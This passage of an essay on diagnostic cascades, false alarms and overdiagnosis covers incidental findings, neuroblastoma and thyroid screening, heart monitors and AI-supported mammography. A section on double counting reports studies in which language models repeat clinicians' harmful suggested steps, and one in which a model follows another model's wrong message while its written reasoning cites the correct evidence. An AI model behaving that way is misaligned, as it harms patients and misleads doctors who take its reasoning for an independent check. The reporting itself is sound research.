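Many cascades stop, but not always for good reasons. *Factors Affecting Adherence to Recommendations for Additional Imaging of Incidental Findings* (2021) found that doctors at one medical center followed 39.1% of recommendations for more imaging after an incidental finding on a CT scan. The figure was 56.8% for patients whose primary care doctor was at the same institution, though where a patient's doctor works has little to do with how dangerous a finding is. In *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, clinicians did not pursue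 follow-up in 45 of 94 cases, while 23 patients had more imaging, four had biopsies and three had surgery. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* reports that 72% of patients with an incidental finding that might be a tumor went straight home, most without a documented follow-up plan.

When doctors neglect a recommendation for follow-up, they may stop a pointless series of tests and treatments, or they may leave a cancer untreated. Software that reminded them of every outstanding recommendation would help some patients and send others for tests they would have been better off without.

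### Adding a second test

In the example of 100,000 people, the monitor raised 5,450 alarms. Suppose that everyone with an alarm takes a second test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and that its errors are unrelated to the monitor's.

| Stage | Has the condition | Does not have it | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone monitored | 500 | 99,500 | 0.5% |
| Alarm | 475 | 4,975 | 8.7% |
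| Alarm and positive second test | 428 | 995 | 30% |

The second test correctly clears 3,980 people but also wrongly clears 47 who have the condition. The other 1,423 people go on to a procedure. If the procedure causes serious complications in 2% of patients, it injures about 28 people, 20 of whom never had the condition.

The second test is still a big improvement. Without it, all 5,450 people would have the procedure, which would injure 109 of them. Suppose, as before, that early treatment spares one in ten people with the condition from serious harm. Going straight to the procedure would then spare 48 people, while testing first spares 43 and injures only 28. But if treatment spared only one in twenty, even testing twice would do more harm than good, sparing 21 people and injuring 28.

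These figures assume that the second test is harmless. If it seriously injures four people in a thousand, it adds 22 injuries, for a total of 50 against the 43 people spared. Giving the second test to everyone with an alarm is then a mistake. But a doctor whose patient has already had two positive results would still be right to go ahead with the procedure, because any injuries from the second test have already happened. The patient has a 30% chance of having the condition and, if so, a one in ten chance of benefiting, so the overall chance of benefit is 3%, against a 2% risk from the procedure.

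### How often routine tests start cascades

Ganguli led three studies that show how common cascades are. The first was a survey of 376 American internists from a national panel of physicians, conducted in early 2019 with a response rate of 44.7%. Almost all the respondents (99.4%) had seen a cascade, and 86.7% said that cascades had harmed their patients. The most common harms were psychological distress, the burden of treatment and cost. Fewer respondents (15.6%) reported physical harm.

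In the same survey, a third of the doctors thought the test that started their most recent cascade may not have been appropriate. Among those who had pursued the finding, 59.1% said it had seemed clinically important, 43.7% were following local or professional norms, 30.8% were worried about being sued and 20.1% said the patient had asked.

These percentages are shares of doctors, so they don't measure how often a cascade does harm. A doctor who has seen one harmful cascade in a whole career counts toward the 86.7% the same as one who sees them every week. The doctors were also answering from memory, and people remember dramatic cases best. Still, 31.1% reported seeing a cascade with no important, treatable result at least monthly, compared with 14.8% for cascades that had one.

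The other two studies used claims from Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, to compare patients who had a test with patients who didn't. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) covered 110,183 cataract surgery patients with no known heart disease. Routine tests before this low-risk operation don't improve outcomes, but 12,408 of them had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

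In the next 90 days, 15.9% of the ECG group had at least one event that the test might have led to, such as a heart scan or a visit to a cardiologist. The comparison group had many such events too, so much of this would have happened anyway. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers attributed 10.9 extra events per 100 patients to the ECG. The estimate fell to 5.1 when they left out heart tests done before the operation, some of which may have been part of preparing for surgery.

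Few patients reached the riskiest steps. The ECG group had 0.15 extra catheterizations per 100 patients, or about 19 in total. But the extra care cost Medicare up to an estimated $35 million a year, about ten times as much as the ECGs.

The true effect may be smaller. Total Medicare spending was $1,707 higher per patient in the ECG group, three times the $565 that the researchers linked to cascades. The rest of the gap may exist because the ECG group was sicker in ways the adjustment missed, which would also inflate the cascade estimate.

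*Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) used the same approach to study 75,275 healthy people who had a Medicare wellness visit in 2014. Nearly one in five had at least one of three routine tests that medical organizations advise against for people without symptoms.

| Routine test | People tested | Extra events per 100 people in 90 days |
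|---|---|---|
| ECG | 5,421 | 6.1 |
| Urinalysis | 7,515 | 5.4 |
| Thyrotropin (a blood test of thyroid function) | 6,534 | −1.0 |

An unnecessary test doesn't always start a cascade. Whether it does may depend on how often the test gives an odd result and how many other tests that result can lead to. Studies of healthy surgical patients have found seemingly abnormal readings on up to 43% of ECGs, and doctors can follow these up with several kinds of heart test. Neither claims study could show which of the extra events helped patients.

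### The cost of fewer alarms

Raising fewer alarms is the obvious way to prevent cascades. The UK Biobank comparison mentioned earlier is a good test of this because it applied both flagging by radiographers and full review by a radiologist to the same 1,000 people. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) reports that the participants, whose average age was 62, had their brain, heart, body and bones scanned for research.

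The radiographers had no specific training in interpreting images, and nobody asked them to search for disease. They flagged 66 people, and a radiologist confirmed a potentially serious finding in 18 of them.

| | Radiographers flag, radiologist confirms | Radiologist reads every scan |
|---|---|---|
| People with a potentially serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Serious final diagnosis | 5 | 21 |
| Not serious, or still uncertain | 13 | 158 |
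| Share with a serious diagnosis | 27.8% | 11.7% |

The radiographers' alarms were more than twice as likely to be right, but they missed 16 serious diagnoses, including three lung tumors, two pituitary tumors, a pancreatic tumor and three aortic aneurysms. The researchers estimated that reading every scan of the 100,000 people UK Biobank planned to scan would find 2,100 serious conditions instead of 500. It would also send 15,800 people for follow-up over something that wasn't serious, instead of 1,300, which is about nine extra false alarms for each extra serious diagnosis.

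UK Biobank told all 179 people and their doctors about the findings. Of the 170 with follow-up data, 134 had more imaging and 109 saw a specialist. Eleven people with a serious diagnosis had an invasive procedure, as did 12 people without a serious diagnosis. The rate was far higher among those with a serious diagnosis, but that group was much smaller.

Of the 145 people who answered, 142 were glad to have been told. Their family doctors were less positive, judging that 51 patients had benefited overall and 35 had been worse off. Even a correct alarm could be unwelcome. One participant, who had a serious diagnosis and faced a dangerous operation, wrote, "I feel as if I was mugged by medical technology."

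UK Biobank kept the radiographer method. Gibson and colleagues argued that a missed disease leaves a participant no worse off than before the scan, whereas a false alarm can do harm. This argument makes sense for a research project that never offered a health check. It is less convincing for a monitor that people rely on to catch disease, because they may assume they are well when it raises no alarm. The study also can't show how much the 16 people gained from an early diagnosis.

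Being selective about what to read or report is a better way to cut alarms than looking less carefully at everything. The brain and heart scans accounted for 17 of the 21 serious diagnoses, while the body scans produced three serious diagnoses and 65 that weren't serious. A radiologist who read only the brain and heart scans would have found most of the serious disease with roughly half the false alarms. The numbers are small, and three of the missed cases were lung tumors, so this isn't a recommendation to ignore the body scans. *Pros and cons of reporting incidental findings in lung cancer screening* similarly suggests reporting only findings that are clinically significant and that doctors can act on.

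### When software starts the cascade

Mueller, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Worthwhile or Not?*, ran commercial software on 1,761 routine brain scans to look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. A burst aneurysm kills between a quarter and half of patients. The software flagged 22% of the scans, and specialists then reviewed the flagged scans. In the general radiology scans, 111 of the 314 spots that the software marked weren't on an artery.

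Mueller and colleagues estimated that routine use of the software would send 4–5% of patients for extra imaging and find a previously missed aneurysm that might need treatment in 0.45–0.74%. The software was useful because the original reports had left out around nine in ten of the incidental aneurysms. But the estimate depends on a specialist stopping about four in five alerts before they lead to another scan.

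Doctors don't always catch the software's mistakes. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* examined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had classified as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The computer was wrong on 442 of them, from 382 patients. The doctors who ordered the tests corrected most of the errors but missed them in 92 patients. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

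The false reading also became a final diagnosis for 43 patients, according to *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*. This is a particular problem if other software uses the medical record. A program that estimates stroke risk, for example, would count the atrial fibrillation as confirmed and might recommend blood thinners. A doctor could then take the recommendation as support for the diagnosis, although both came from the same misread ECG.

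### Counting the same signal twice

In the group of 100,000, the odds that a person has the condition are 1 to 199. An alarm is 19 times as likely in someone who has the condition as in someone who doesn't (95% against 5%), so after an alarm the odds are 19 to 199, a probability of 8.7%.

Suppose a second program finds this alarm in the record and raises its own alarm because of it. Nobody has learned anything new, so the probability is still 8.7%. But anyone who treats the two alarms as independent will multiply by 19 again:

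$$\frac{1}{199} \times 19 \times 19 = \frac{361}{199}$$

That is a probability of 64%, and a third copy of the alarm would raise it to 97%. At 64%, a doctor might well skip the second test and go straight to the procedure. Performing the procedure on all 5,450 people would injure 109 of them instead of 28.

Engineers who combine readings from several sensors call this rumor propagation. As *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) explains, the solution is to divide out whatever the sensors have in common. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two sets of measurements and $x$ is the thing to estimate, then

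$$P(x \mid Z_1 \cup Z_2) \propto \frac{P(x \mid Z_1)\,P(x \mid Z_2)}{P(x \mid Z_1 \cap Z_2)}$$

When both alarms come from a single signal, the three terms on the right are equal, and the answer goes back to 8.7%. But this requires tracking which information is shared, and that usually takes a lot of computation, even in a network of sensors designed to work together.

Medical records reflect what clinicians already suspected as well as what they measured. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that models can pick up these suspicions from how often staff check a patient and from unplanned blood tests, scans and consultations. Suppose a sepsis alert leads a nurse to check a patient more often and a doctor to order a lactate test. If the model uses those actions as inputs, its next score could rise because of its own earlier alert, before the lab returns a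 result.

No studies seem to have followed an alarm through several linked AI systems in real use and counted the extra tests or injuries. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for research on how errors spread between AI agents. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes a way to measure part of the problem by giving language models overlapping reports for which the correct probability is known exactly.

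The closest measurements come from experiments in which a language model sees someone else's conclusion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 difficult published cases, first alone and then with a clinician's suggested diagnoses and next steps. Although they told the models to do their own analysis, the share of answers that included at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 20.3% without the suggestions to 53.8% with them.

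Some of this influence was useful. When the notes came from an expert, the models included the correct diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they copied it. Lopez and colleagues also tried notes that left out the correct diagnosis and suggested harmful next steps. GPT-4o, an older model, repeated 77.8% of the steps that reviewers had classed as potentially fatal, the most dangerous category. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%.

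The models often copied a harmful step in some runs but not in others, which makes the copying easier to filter out. The researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the harmful steps that a model repeated in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut repetition of the most dangerous steps from 32.1% to 5.3%.

Giving a model better evidence may not stop it from copying another model's mistake. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested a model that had enough information to answer correctly, and changed only the message it received from another model. When it followed a wrong message, its written reasoning cited the correct evidence but still adopted the other model's conclusion. A doctor who skimmed that reasoning could easily mistake it for an independent check.

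## When the finding is real but treating it does not help

A second test or a specialist's review can catch a false alarm, but neither prevents overdiagnosis, because the condition really is there.

Among the 100,000 people monitored, 428 had the condition and tested positive twice. Suppose that a quarter of them, or 107 people, would never have had any symptoms. Doctors treat all 428 because they can't tell from the results which 107 those are. Those 107 can't benefit from the treatment, and some will suffer side effects. Piessens and colleagues point out that the diagnosis itself also causes fear and can make it harder to get life or health insurance.

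Every accuracy measure counts the 107 people whose treatment does not help them as successes. If engineers found a way to avoid flagging them, the two tests together would flag 321 of the 500 people with the condition instead of 428. Sensitivity would fall from 86% to 64%, and the share of positive results that are correct would fall from 30% to 24%. Anyone who chose between the two versions on accuracy would therefore pick the one that leads to their treatment.

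### How early detection misleads

Some conditions never get worse. A tumor can stop growing, grow too slowly to matter or disappear without treatment. Other conditions would eventually cause trouble, but the person dies of something else first.

The earlier a monitor detects a disease, the more likely the patient is to die of something else before symptoms appear. If older people each have a 5% chance per year of dying from another cause, about 14% of those flagged three years before symptoms would die before noticing any. If they were flagged ten years before, about 40% would. Earlier detection can therefore increase overdiagnosis even when every case is getting worse.

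Early detection also distorts survival statistics, which usually measure time from diagnosis. Suppose a group of patients would notice symptoms at 67 and die at 70. If screening finds their disease at 63 but treatment doesn't help, they still die at 70. Their survival after diagnosis rises from three years to seven, and the share alive five years after diagnosis rises from 0% to 100%, although nobody lives longer. This distortion is called lead-time bias, and the lead time is how much earlier screening finds a disease than symptoms would have.

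Length bias arises because slow diseases are detectable for longer. Suppose a disease has a fast form and a slow form, and 100 people a year develop each. Tests can detect the fast form for six months before symptoms appear and the slow form for four years. At any moment about 50 people have a detectable fast case and 400 have a detectable slow one. A perfect one-time screen would find all 450, and 89% of them would be slow cases, although the two forms develop equally often. The patients found by screening would do better as a group than patients diagnosed from symptoms, even if treatment did nothing.

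Overdiagnosis can inflate survival rates even more. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) reports that after Kyoto began screening infants for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue, survival among children with the disease rose from 17.1% to 72.2%. Finding harmless tumors could by itself produce a rise like that. If 10 children have a dangerous tumor and 8 die, 20% survive. If screening then finds 20 more children whose tumors would have disappeared on their own, 22 of the 30 survive, or 73%, even though the same 8 children die.

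Counting deaths per 100,000 people in the whole population avoids these distortions, because extra diagnoses don't change the size of the population.

### Screening infants for neuroblastoma

Neuroblastoma looked like an ideal disease to screen for. About 90% of children who come to a doctor with it have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, and doctors cure about 90% of those diagnosed before 18 months (Woods, 2021, *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*). Japan extended screening nationwide in the mid-1980s, and some North American doctors wanted to do the same without waiting for a trial.

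From 1989 to 1994, Quebec offered urine tests for neuroblastoma to all babies at three weeks and six months. Researchers compared about 500,000 births there with 2.4 million in regions that had no screening. They expected 54.5 cases in Quebec and found 118. Nearly all the extra cases were in babies under one, and cases among older children did not drop later. By the age of nine, 4.8 children per 100,000 in Quebec had died of the disease, compared with 3.3 to 5.3 in the other regions.

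German researchers thought that Quebec and Japan might be testing too early, so they tested children at about one year of age. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) reports that 6 of Germany's 16 states offered the test and the other 10 served as controls. Nearly 1.5 million children took it. The test found tumors in 149 children, 3 of whom had died by the time the study was published. Another 55 children developed neuroblastoma after a normal result, and 14 of them had died.

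The test caught 73% of the tumors, but 14 of the 17 deaths were among children whose result had been normal. Advanced disease was about as common in screened children as in the control states (3.7 and 3.8 cases per 100,000). After at least ten years of follow-up, there were 3.5 deaths per 100,000 births in the states that offered screening and 3.8 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

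Neither trial assigned children at random, so differences between regions could have hidden a small benefit. But the two trials tested children at different ages in different countries and got nearly the same result, which has a good biological explanation. Woods reports that most of the tumors found by screening were of a type that disappears or responds to mild treatment. The dangerous ones often didn't release the chemicals, grew too fast for the test to catch, or resisted treatment even when small.

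Japan ended its national program in 2003, according to *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality*. Woods cites an estimate that the trials spared 9,200 children in the United States and Canada from unnecessary treatment.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

Thyroid screening spread in South Korea without a plan after the country launched a national program for other cancers in 1999 and clinics began offering cheap thyroid ultrasounds as well. By 2011 the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times its 1993 level, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. Tumors under 20 millimeters accounted for 94.4% of the increase between 1999 and 2008, according to a study of 5,796 patients described in MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions*.

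Ahn, Kim and Welch drew international attention to the problem in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (2014). They found that regions with more screening had more thyroid cancer, while deaths stayed at the same low level. Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, quotes their figures on the harm. Of more than 15,000 Koreans who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a lack of the hormone that controls calcium in the blood, and 2% had a paralyzed vocal cord. Most patients need thyroid hormone for the rest of their lives.

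Differences between income groups suggest that the increase in thyroid cancer diagnoses came from screening rather than a real rise in disease. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that richer Koreans had more screening, more thyroid cancer and more surgical complications, while poorer Koreans were more likely to die of it. For lung cancer and stroke, richer people had both fewer cases and fewer deaths. Apart from access to scans, it is hard to think of a reason why thyroid cancer would be diagnosed mainly in the rich and rarely kill them.

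Thyroid cancer diagnoses in Korea fell as worry about overdiagnosis grew. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, studied 434,228 patients and found that new cases dropped from 91.9 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015. Patients also had less surgery. By 2018, more than half of thyroid cancer operations left part of the gland in place, and 14.9% of patients had no operation, up from 7.9% in 2012.

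Kim and colleagues also found that thyroid cancer deaths rose from 0.76 per 1,000 patients per year among those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Worried by the increase, they asked whether doctors had begun to overlook dangerous tumors.

That is possible, but deaths per patient should rise when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumors, for the same reason that survival in Kyoto rose when doctors started diagnosing them. If diagnoses fell by 45% and deaths stayed the same, the death rate among patients would be about 1.8 times as high. It was actually 3.6 times as high, so something else must have contributed. The length of follow-up may be one factor. Follow-up ended in 2019, so patients diagnosed in 2018 were followed for at most two years, and aggressive thyroid cancers tend to kill soon after diagnosis.

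Counting only deaths within a year of diagnosis avoids most of that problem. These deaths were lowest for patients diagnosed from 2012 to 2014, then returned to about the level of 2005 to 2011. Kim and colleagues also cite studies in which deaths across the whole population kept falling after diagnoses dropped. This is mostly reassuring, though a few years of data can't rule out some missed cancers.

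Thyroid cancer is still South Korea's most common cancer, with 35,440 new cases in 2023, according to Financial News (2026). Its five-year relative survival rate is 100.2%, which means patients are slightly more likely to be alive after five years than similar people in the general population. This is probably because many of the tumors are harmless and people who get scans are healthier to begin with.

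### Implanted heart monitors

The LOOP trial (Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2021, *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*) tested a monitor that runs continuously, as most AI monitors do. It recruited 6,004 Danes aged 70 to 90 who had a risk factor for stroke but no known atrial fibrillation. Atrial fibrillation can cause strokes by sending clots to the brain, and anticoagulants (blood thinners) prevent many of these strokes.

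The researchers randomly assigned a quarter of the participants to have a small heart monitor implanted under the skin. A doctor reviewed its transmissions every day. If an episode of atrial fibrillation lasted at least six minutes, the team contacted the participant and recommended anticoagulants. The median follow-up was just over five years.

| Outcome | Implanted monitor (1,501 people) | Usual care (4,503 people) |
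|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Started anticoagulants | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke or other arterial clot | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Death from any cause | 11.2% | 11.3% |

Strokes and clots were 20% less frequent with the monitor, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% less frequent to 5% more frequent. The increase in bleeding was also uncertain.

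Svendsen and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a 35% reduction, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. When they left out people who never received the monitor and stopped counting those who gave it up early, the reduction was 30% and statistically significant. People who stick with a monitor may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

The six-minute threshold may explain why the extra detection achieved so little. A continuous monitor picks up short episodes that neither patient nor doctor would have noticed. Svendsen and colleagues cite a registry study in which stroke risk rose significantly when episodes lasted more than 23.5 hours. Some participants may have taken anticoagulants for episodes that posed little danger.

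Other trials suggest that screening for atrial fibrillation helps a little. *Clinical outcomes of atrial fibrillation screening* combined LOOP with six other trials, 76,458 people in total, and found 7% fewer strokes and clots with screening and no effect on major bleeding or deaths. The reduction in strokes and clots was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when LOOP was left out. If the estimate is right, screening 148 people aged 75 would prevent one stroke or clot over ten years.

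Two further trials tested anticoagulants in people whose implanted devices had detected atrial fibrillation. According to *2026 Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society (APHRS) Guidelines (Part I)* (2026), the drugs prevented about 0.3 strokes for every 100 people treated for a year and caused 0.7 to 1.6 major bleeds. They are worth taking only if a stroke is at least two to five times as bad as a major bleed. Many patients may think it is, so atrial fibrillation found this way can do harm, unlike most of the neuroblastomas. But the benefit of treating it is much smaller than doctors would expect based on patients with symptoms.

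### Why estimates of overdiagnosis differ so much

Researchers estimate overdiagnosis by comparing groups. If screening only finds cases early, it should produce extra cases at first and fewer later. Any extra cases that never balance out are overdiagnosed:

$$\text{overdiagnosed cases} = \text{extra cases during screening} - \text{cases missing later}$$

Spix, Michaelis and colleagues (2003), in *Lead-time and overdiagnosis estimation in neuroblastoma screening*, applied this method to the German trial. They estimated that screening found 1.0 case per 100,000 children an average of 15 months earlier than symptoms would have, and overdiagnosed 6.8 per 100,000, or about 100 of the 149 tumors.

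Overdiagnosis is easy to estimate for neuroblastoma because the lead time is short and few young children die of anything else. For breast cancer, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports overdiagnosis estimates from about 10% to more than 50%.

A made-up example shows how one set of results can produce very different percentages. Two equal groups of women differ only in that one is screened for ten years. In those years doctors diagnose 2,400 cancers in the screened group, 1,000 of them through screening, and 2,000 in the other group. Over the next ten years, when neither group is screened, they diagnose 1,700 in the group that had been screened and 2,000 in the other.

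| When researchers count | Extra cancers | Divided by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When screening ends | 400 | 1,000 cancers found by screening | 40% |
| Ten years later | 100 | 1,000 cancers found by screening | 10% |
| Ten years later | 100 | 4,000 cancers in the unscreened group | 2.5% |

The 40% figure is wrong because it counts 300 early diagnoses as overdiagnoses. But 10% and 2.5% are correct answers to different questions. A woman whose cancer was found by screening would want to know the 10% figure.

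Following a trial for longer doesn't always give a better estimate of overdiagnosis. If the unscreened group starts screening when the trial ends, its own early and harmless cancers will make the difference between the groups look too small. Without a control group, researchers have to guess how many cancers would have occurred without screening, and a real rise in the disease looks the same as overdiagnosis. For papillary thyroid cancer in the United States, one historical estimate of overdiagnosis is as high as 94%. JAMA Network Open's *Overdiagnosis of papillary thyroid cancer* concludes that overdiagnosis remains substantial even after allowing for a possible real rise.

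Researchers also disagree about the definition of overdiagnosis. Piessens and colleagues note that some count only conditions that would never have caused symptoms, while others include any diagnosis that did more harm than good.

### The case that overdiagnosis is exaggerated

Some doctors think the problem is overblown. The thoracic surgeon Frederic Grannis makes their case in *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis* (2026). In 2007, H. Gilbert Welch, who co-wrote the Korean study, and other doctors suggested that up to 80% of the lung cancers found by CT screening might be overdiagnosed. Grannis's best evidence is that the National Lung Screening Trial later found only 1% more lung cancers in the group that had CT scans.

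The two percentages have different denominators, since the first is a share of the cancers found by scans and the second compares all lung cancers in two groups. Even so, an overall excess of 1% seems hard to reconcile with anything close to 80%. Estimates of overdiagnosis for one cancer shouldn't be applied to another.

Grannis also points out that American deaths from the five cancers doctors most often screen for (cervical, breast, prostate, colon and lung) have fallen steadily since 1990, and that doctors now diagnose these cancers at earlier stages. Grannis argues that a successful screening program should produce more diagnoses and fewer deaths. Welch sees strong evidence of overdiagnosis when diagnoses rise but deaths and the mix of stages stay the same.

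National trends can't settle whether screening works, because deaths also fall when treatment improves or fewer people smoke. The lower death rates from breast cancer in studies of organized mammography, mentioned earlier, are better evidence that it does. But a program can save some women and overdiagnose others, so fewer deaths don't show that overdiagnosis is rare.

The shift to earlier stages is also weaker evidence than it looks. In Germany, neuroblastoma screening roughly doubled the number of diagnosed cases without reducing the number of advanced ones, so a larger share of cases were at an early stage. A fall in the number of advanced cancers per 100,000 people would be much stronger evidence.

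Last, Grannis argues that doctors can now watch slow-growing cancers instead of treating them. This reduces the harm, and patients in South Korea have benefited from the change. But Piessens and colleagues note that surveillance causes anxiety, requires repeated tests, and often ends in treatment anyway. They also found that how seriously health professionals took overdiagnosis tended to match their overall view of screening, which may partly explain why the debate has lasted so long.

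### AI-supported mammography

The best trial of AI in screening so far is MASAI, which included about 106,000 Swedish women. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

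Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the main result, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
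|---|---|---|
| Interim analysis of 80,020 women | | |
| Cancers found by screening | 244 | 203 |
| Invasive | 184 | 165 |
| In situ | 60 | 38 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Final analysis | | |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial shows that AI can cut the reading workload by 44% without a large increase in missed cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI passed, but the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

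Equal specificity is good evidence that the AI didn't cause more false alarms. It says nothing about overdiagnosis, which counts as correct detection.

In the interim results, 22 of the 41 extra cancers in the AI group were in situ, compared with only 38 of the 203 cancers in the other group. This gave some reason for concern, because in situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue and some never would. The later results are more encouraging. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a total increase of 29% in cancers found, and says most of the cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more likely to be dangerous, though some grow too slowly to ever cause harm.

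Higher sensitivity doesn't show that treating the extra cancers helps either. Researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found by screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so finding harmless cancers raises it too. The final figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Interval cancers numbered 82 with AI and 93 without. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78%.

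The method that Spix and colleagues used for neuroblastoma gives a rough estimate of how many extra cancers remain unexplained. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, and 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. The other 65 could include cancers that would have caused symptoms later and cancers that never would have, and part of the difference could be chance. Later rounds of screening could help to separate these explanations if both groups then have the same kind of screening. If the AI found dangerous cancers early, those rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

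### Using AI to choose who gets an MRI

The ScreenTrustMRI trial, published in the Lancet on November 30, 2026, used AI to look for high-risk women whose mammograms were normal (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). The software selected 1,315 women, and the researchers randomly assigned them to have an extra MRI scan or not.

The main outcome was "early detection failure" within 27 months, meaning an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 millimeters or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without. If the two groups were equal in size, that is about 3 women compared with 17. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few cases.

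Selecting women by risk also seems to make each scan more useful. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women selected by AI, compared with 4.1 in DENSE, an earlier trial that selected women with extremely dense breasts. In women like those in DENSE, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts false positives at about 80 per 1,000 MRI scans. That is about 20 for each interval cancer prevented. If the false-positive rate were the same for women selected by AI, the figure would be about four.

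The trial's endpoint counts cancers that doctors found too late, so it can't measure overdiagnosis. If MRI found ten harmless cancers per 1,000 women, all ten women would be treated unnecessarily, and the rate of early detection failure would still be 4.8. ScreenTrustMRI is strong evidence that MRI finds dangerous-looking cancers sooner in these women. Researchers would need to compare all cancers over many years to estimate how many harmless ones MRI also finds, and run a much larger trial to show whether fewer women die.

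### Selling risk scores directly to women

Companies are already selling AI tests without those answers. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared Clairity Breast, the $249 test mentioned earlier, in June 2025, and the health company Everlywell sells it to women without a doctor's order. The developer trained the model on millions of mammograms matched with the women's outcomes over the next five years. The test classes a five-year risk of breast cancer below 1.7% as average, 1.7% to 3% as intermediate and anything above 3% as high.

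Of 1,000 women whose score shows a high five-year risk of 4%, about 960 will not be diagnosed with breast cancer in that time, but all 1,000 may have to decide whether to have extra scans or take preventive drugs. Lin, the family doctor who questioned whether the test helps patients, notes that trials of the preventive drugs tamoxifen and raloxifene found fewer breast cancer diagnoses but not fewer breast cancer deaths.

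Schwitzer cites objections from two other doctors. Debra Monticciolo, who chairs the American College of Radiology's breast screening group, fears that women with low scores will skip mammograms. Welch is more concerned about women with high scores, who will have more scans and biopsies and, almost inevitably, more diagnoses of cancers that would never have threatened them.

ScreenTrustMRI is partial evidence against the complaint that risk scores lead to nothing useful. But it tested different software, and its researchers arranged the MRI scans. A woman who buys a score online gets a report and advice to show it to her doctor, who may have no clear guidance on what to do next.

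The trial doesn't address Welch's deeper objection that the software predicts the wrong thing. A model trained on diagnoses learns to find women whom doctors will diagnose, including those whose cancers are harmless. Welch would rather have a test that predicts who is likely to die of breast cancer, because those are the women whom early treatment could save. Such a test would be much harder to build because deaths from breast cancer are far rarer than diagnoses and often come many years later, so developers would need data on more women, followed for much longer.

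## Constant monitoring and alarm fatigue

Breast screening software can raise a false alarm once every year or two, when a patient is screened. A wearable sensor can raise one every day, and a hospital monitor can raise one every few seconds. An error rate that looks tiny for a single test can become a serious problem when testing is continuous.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a monitor checks healthy people once a day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. If each day's result is independent of the others, the share of people who get at least one false alarm in $n$ days is

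$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, and each day's errors are independent, it will flag about 26% of healthy people within 30 days and 97% within a year. To flag only 1% of healthy people in a year, it would need a daily false alarm rate of about 1 in 36,000.

In practice, errors tend to repeat because their cause, such as a pacemaker or a loose sensor, is often still there the next day. The table shows how this affects 1,000 healthy people if the average daily error rate stays at 1%.

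| Source of the false alarms | Flagged within 30 days | Flagged within a year | False alarms in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 26% | 97% | 3,650 |
| Half from 10 people, half from the rest by chance | 15% | 84% | 3,650 |
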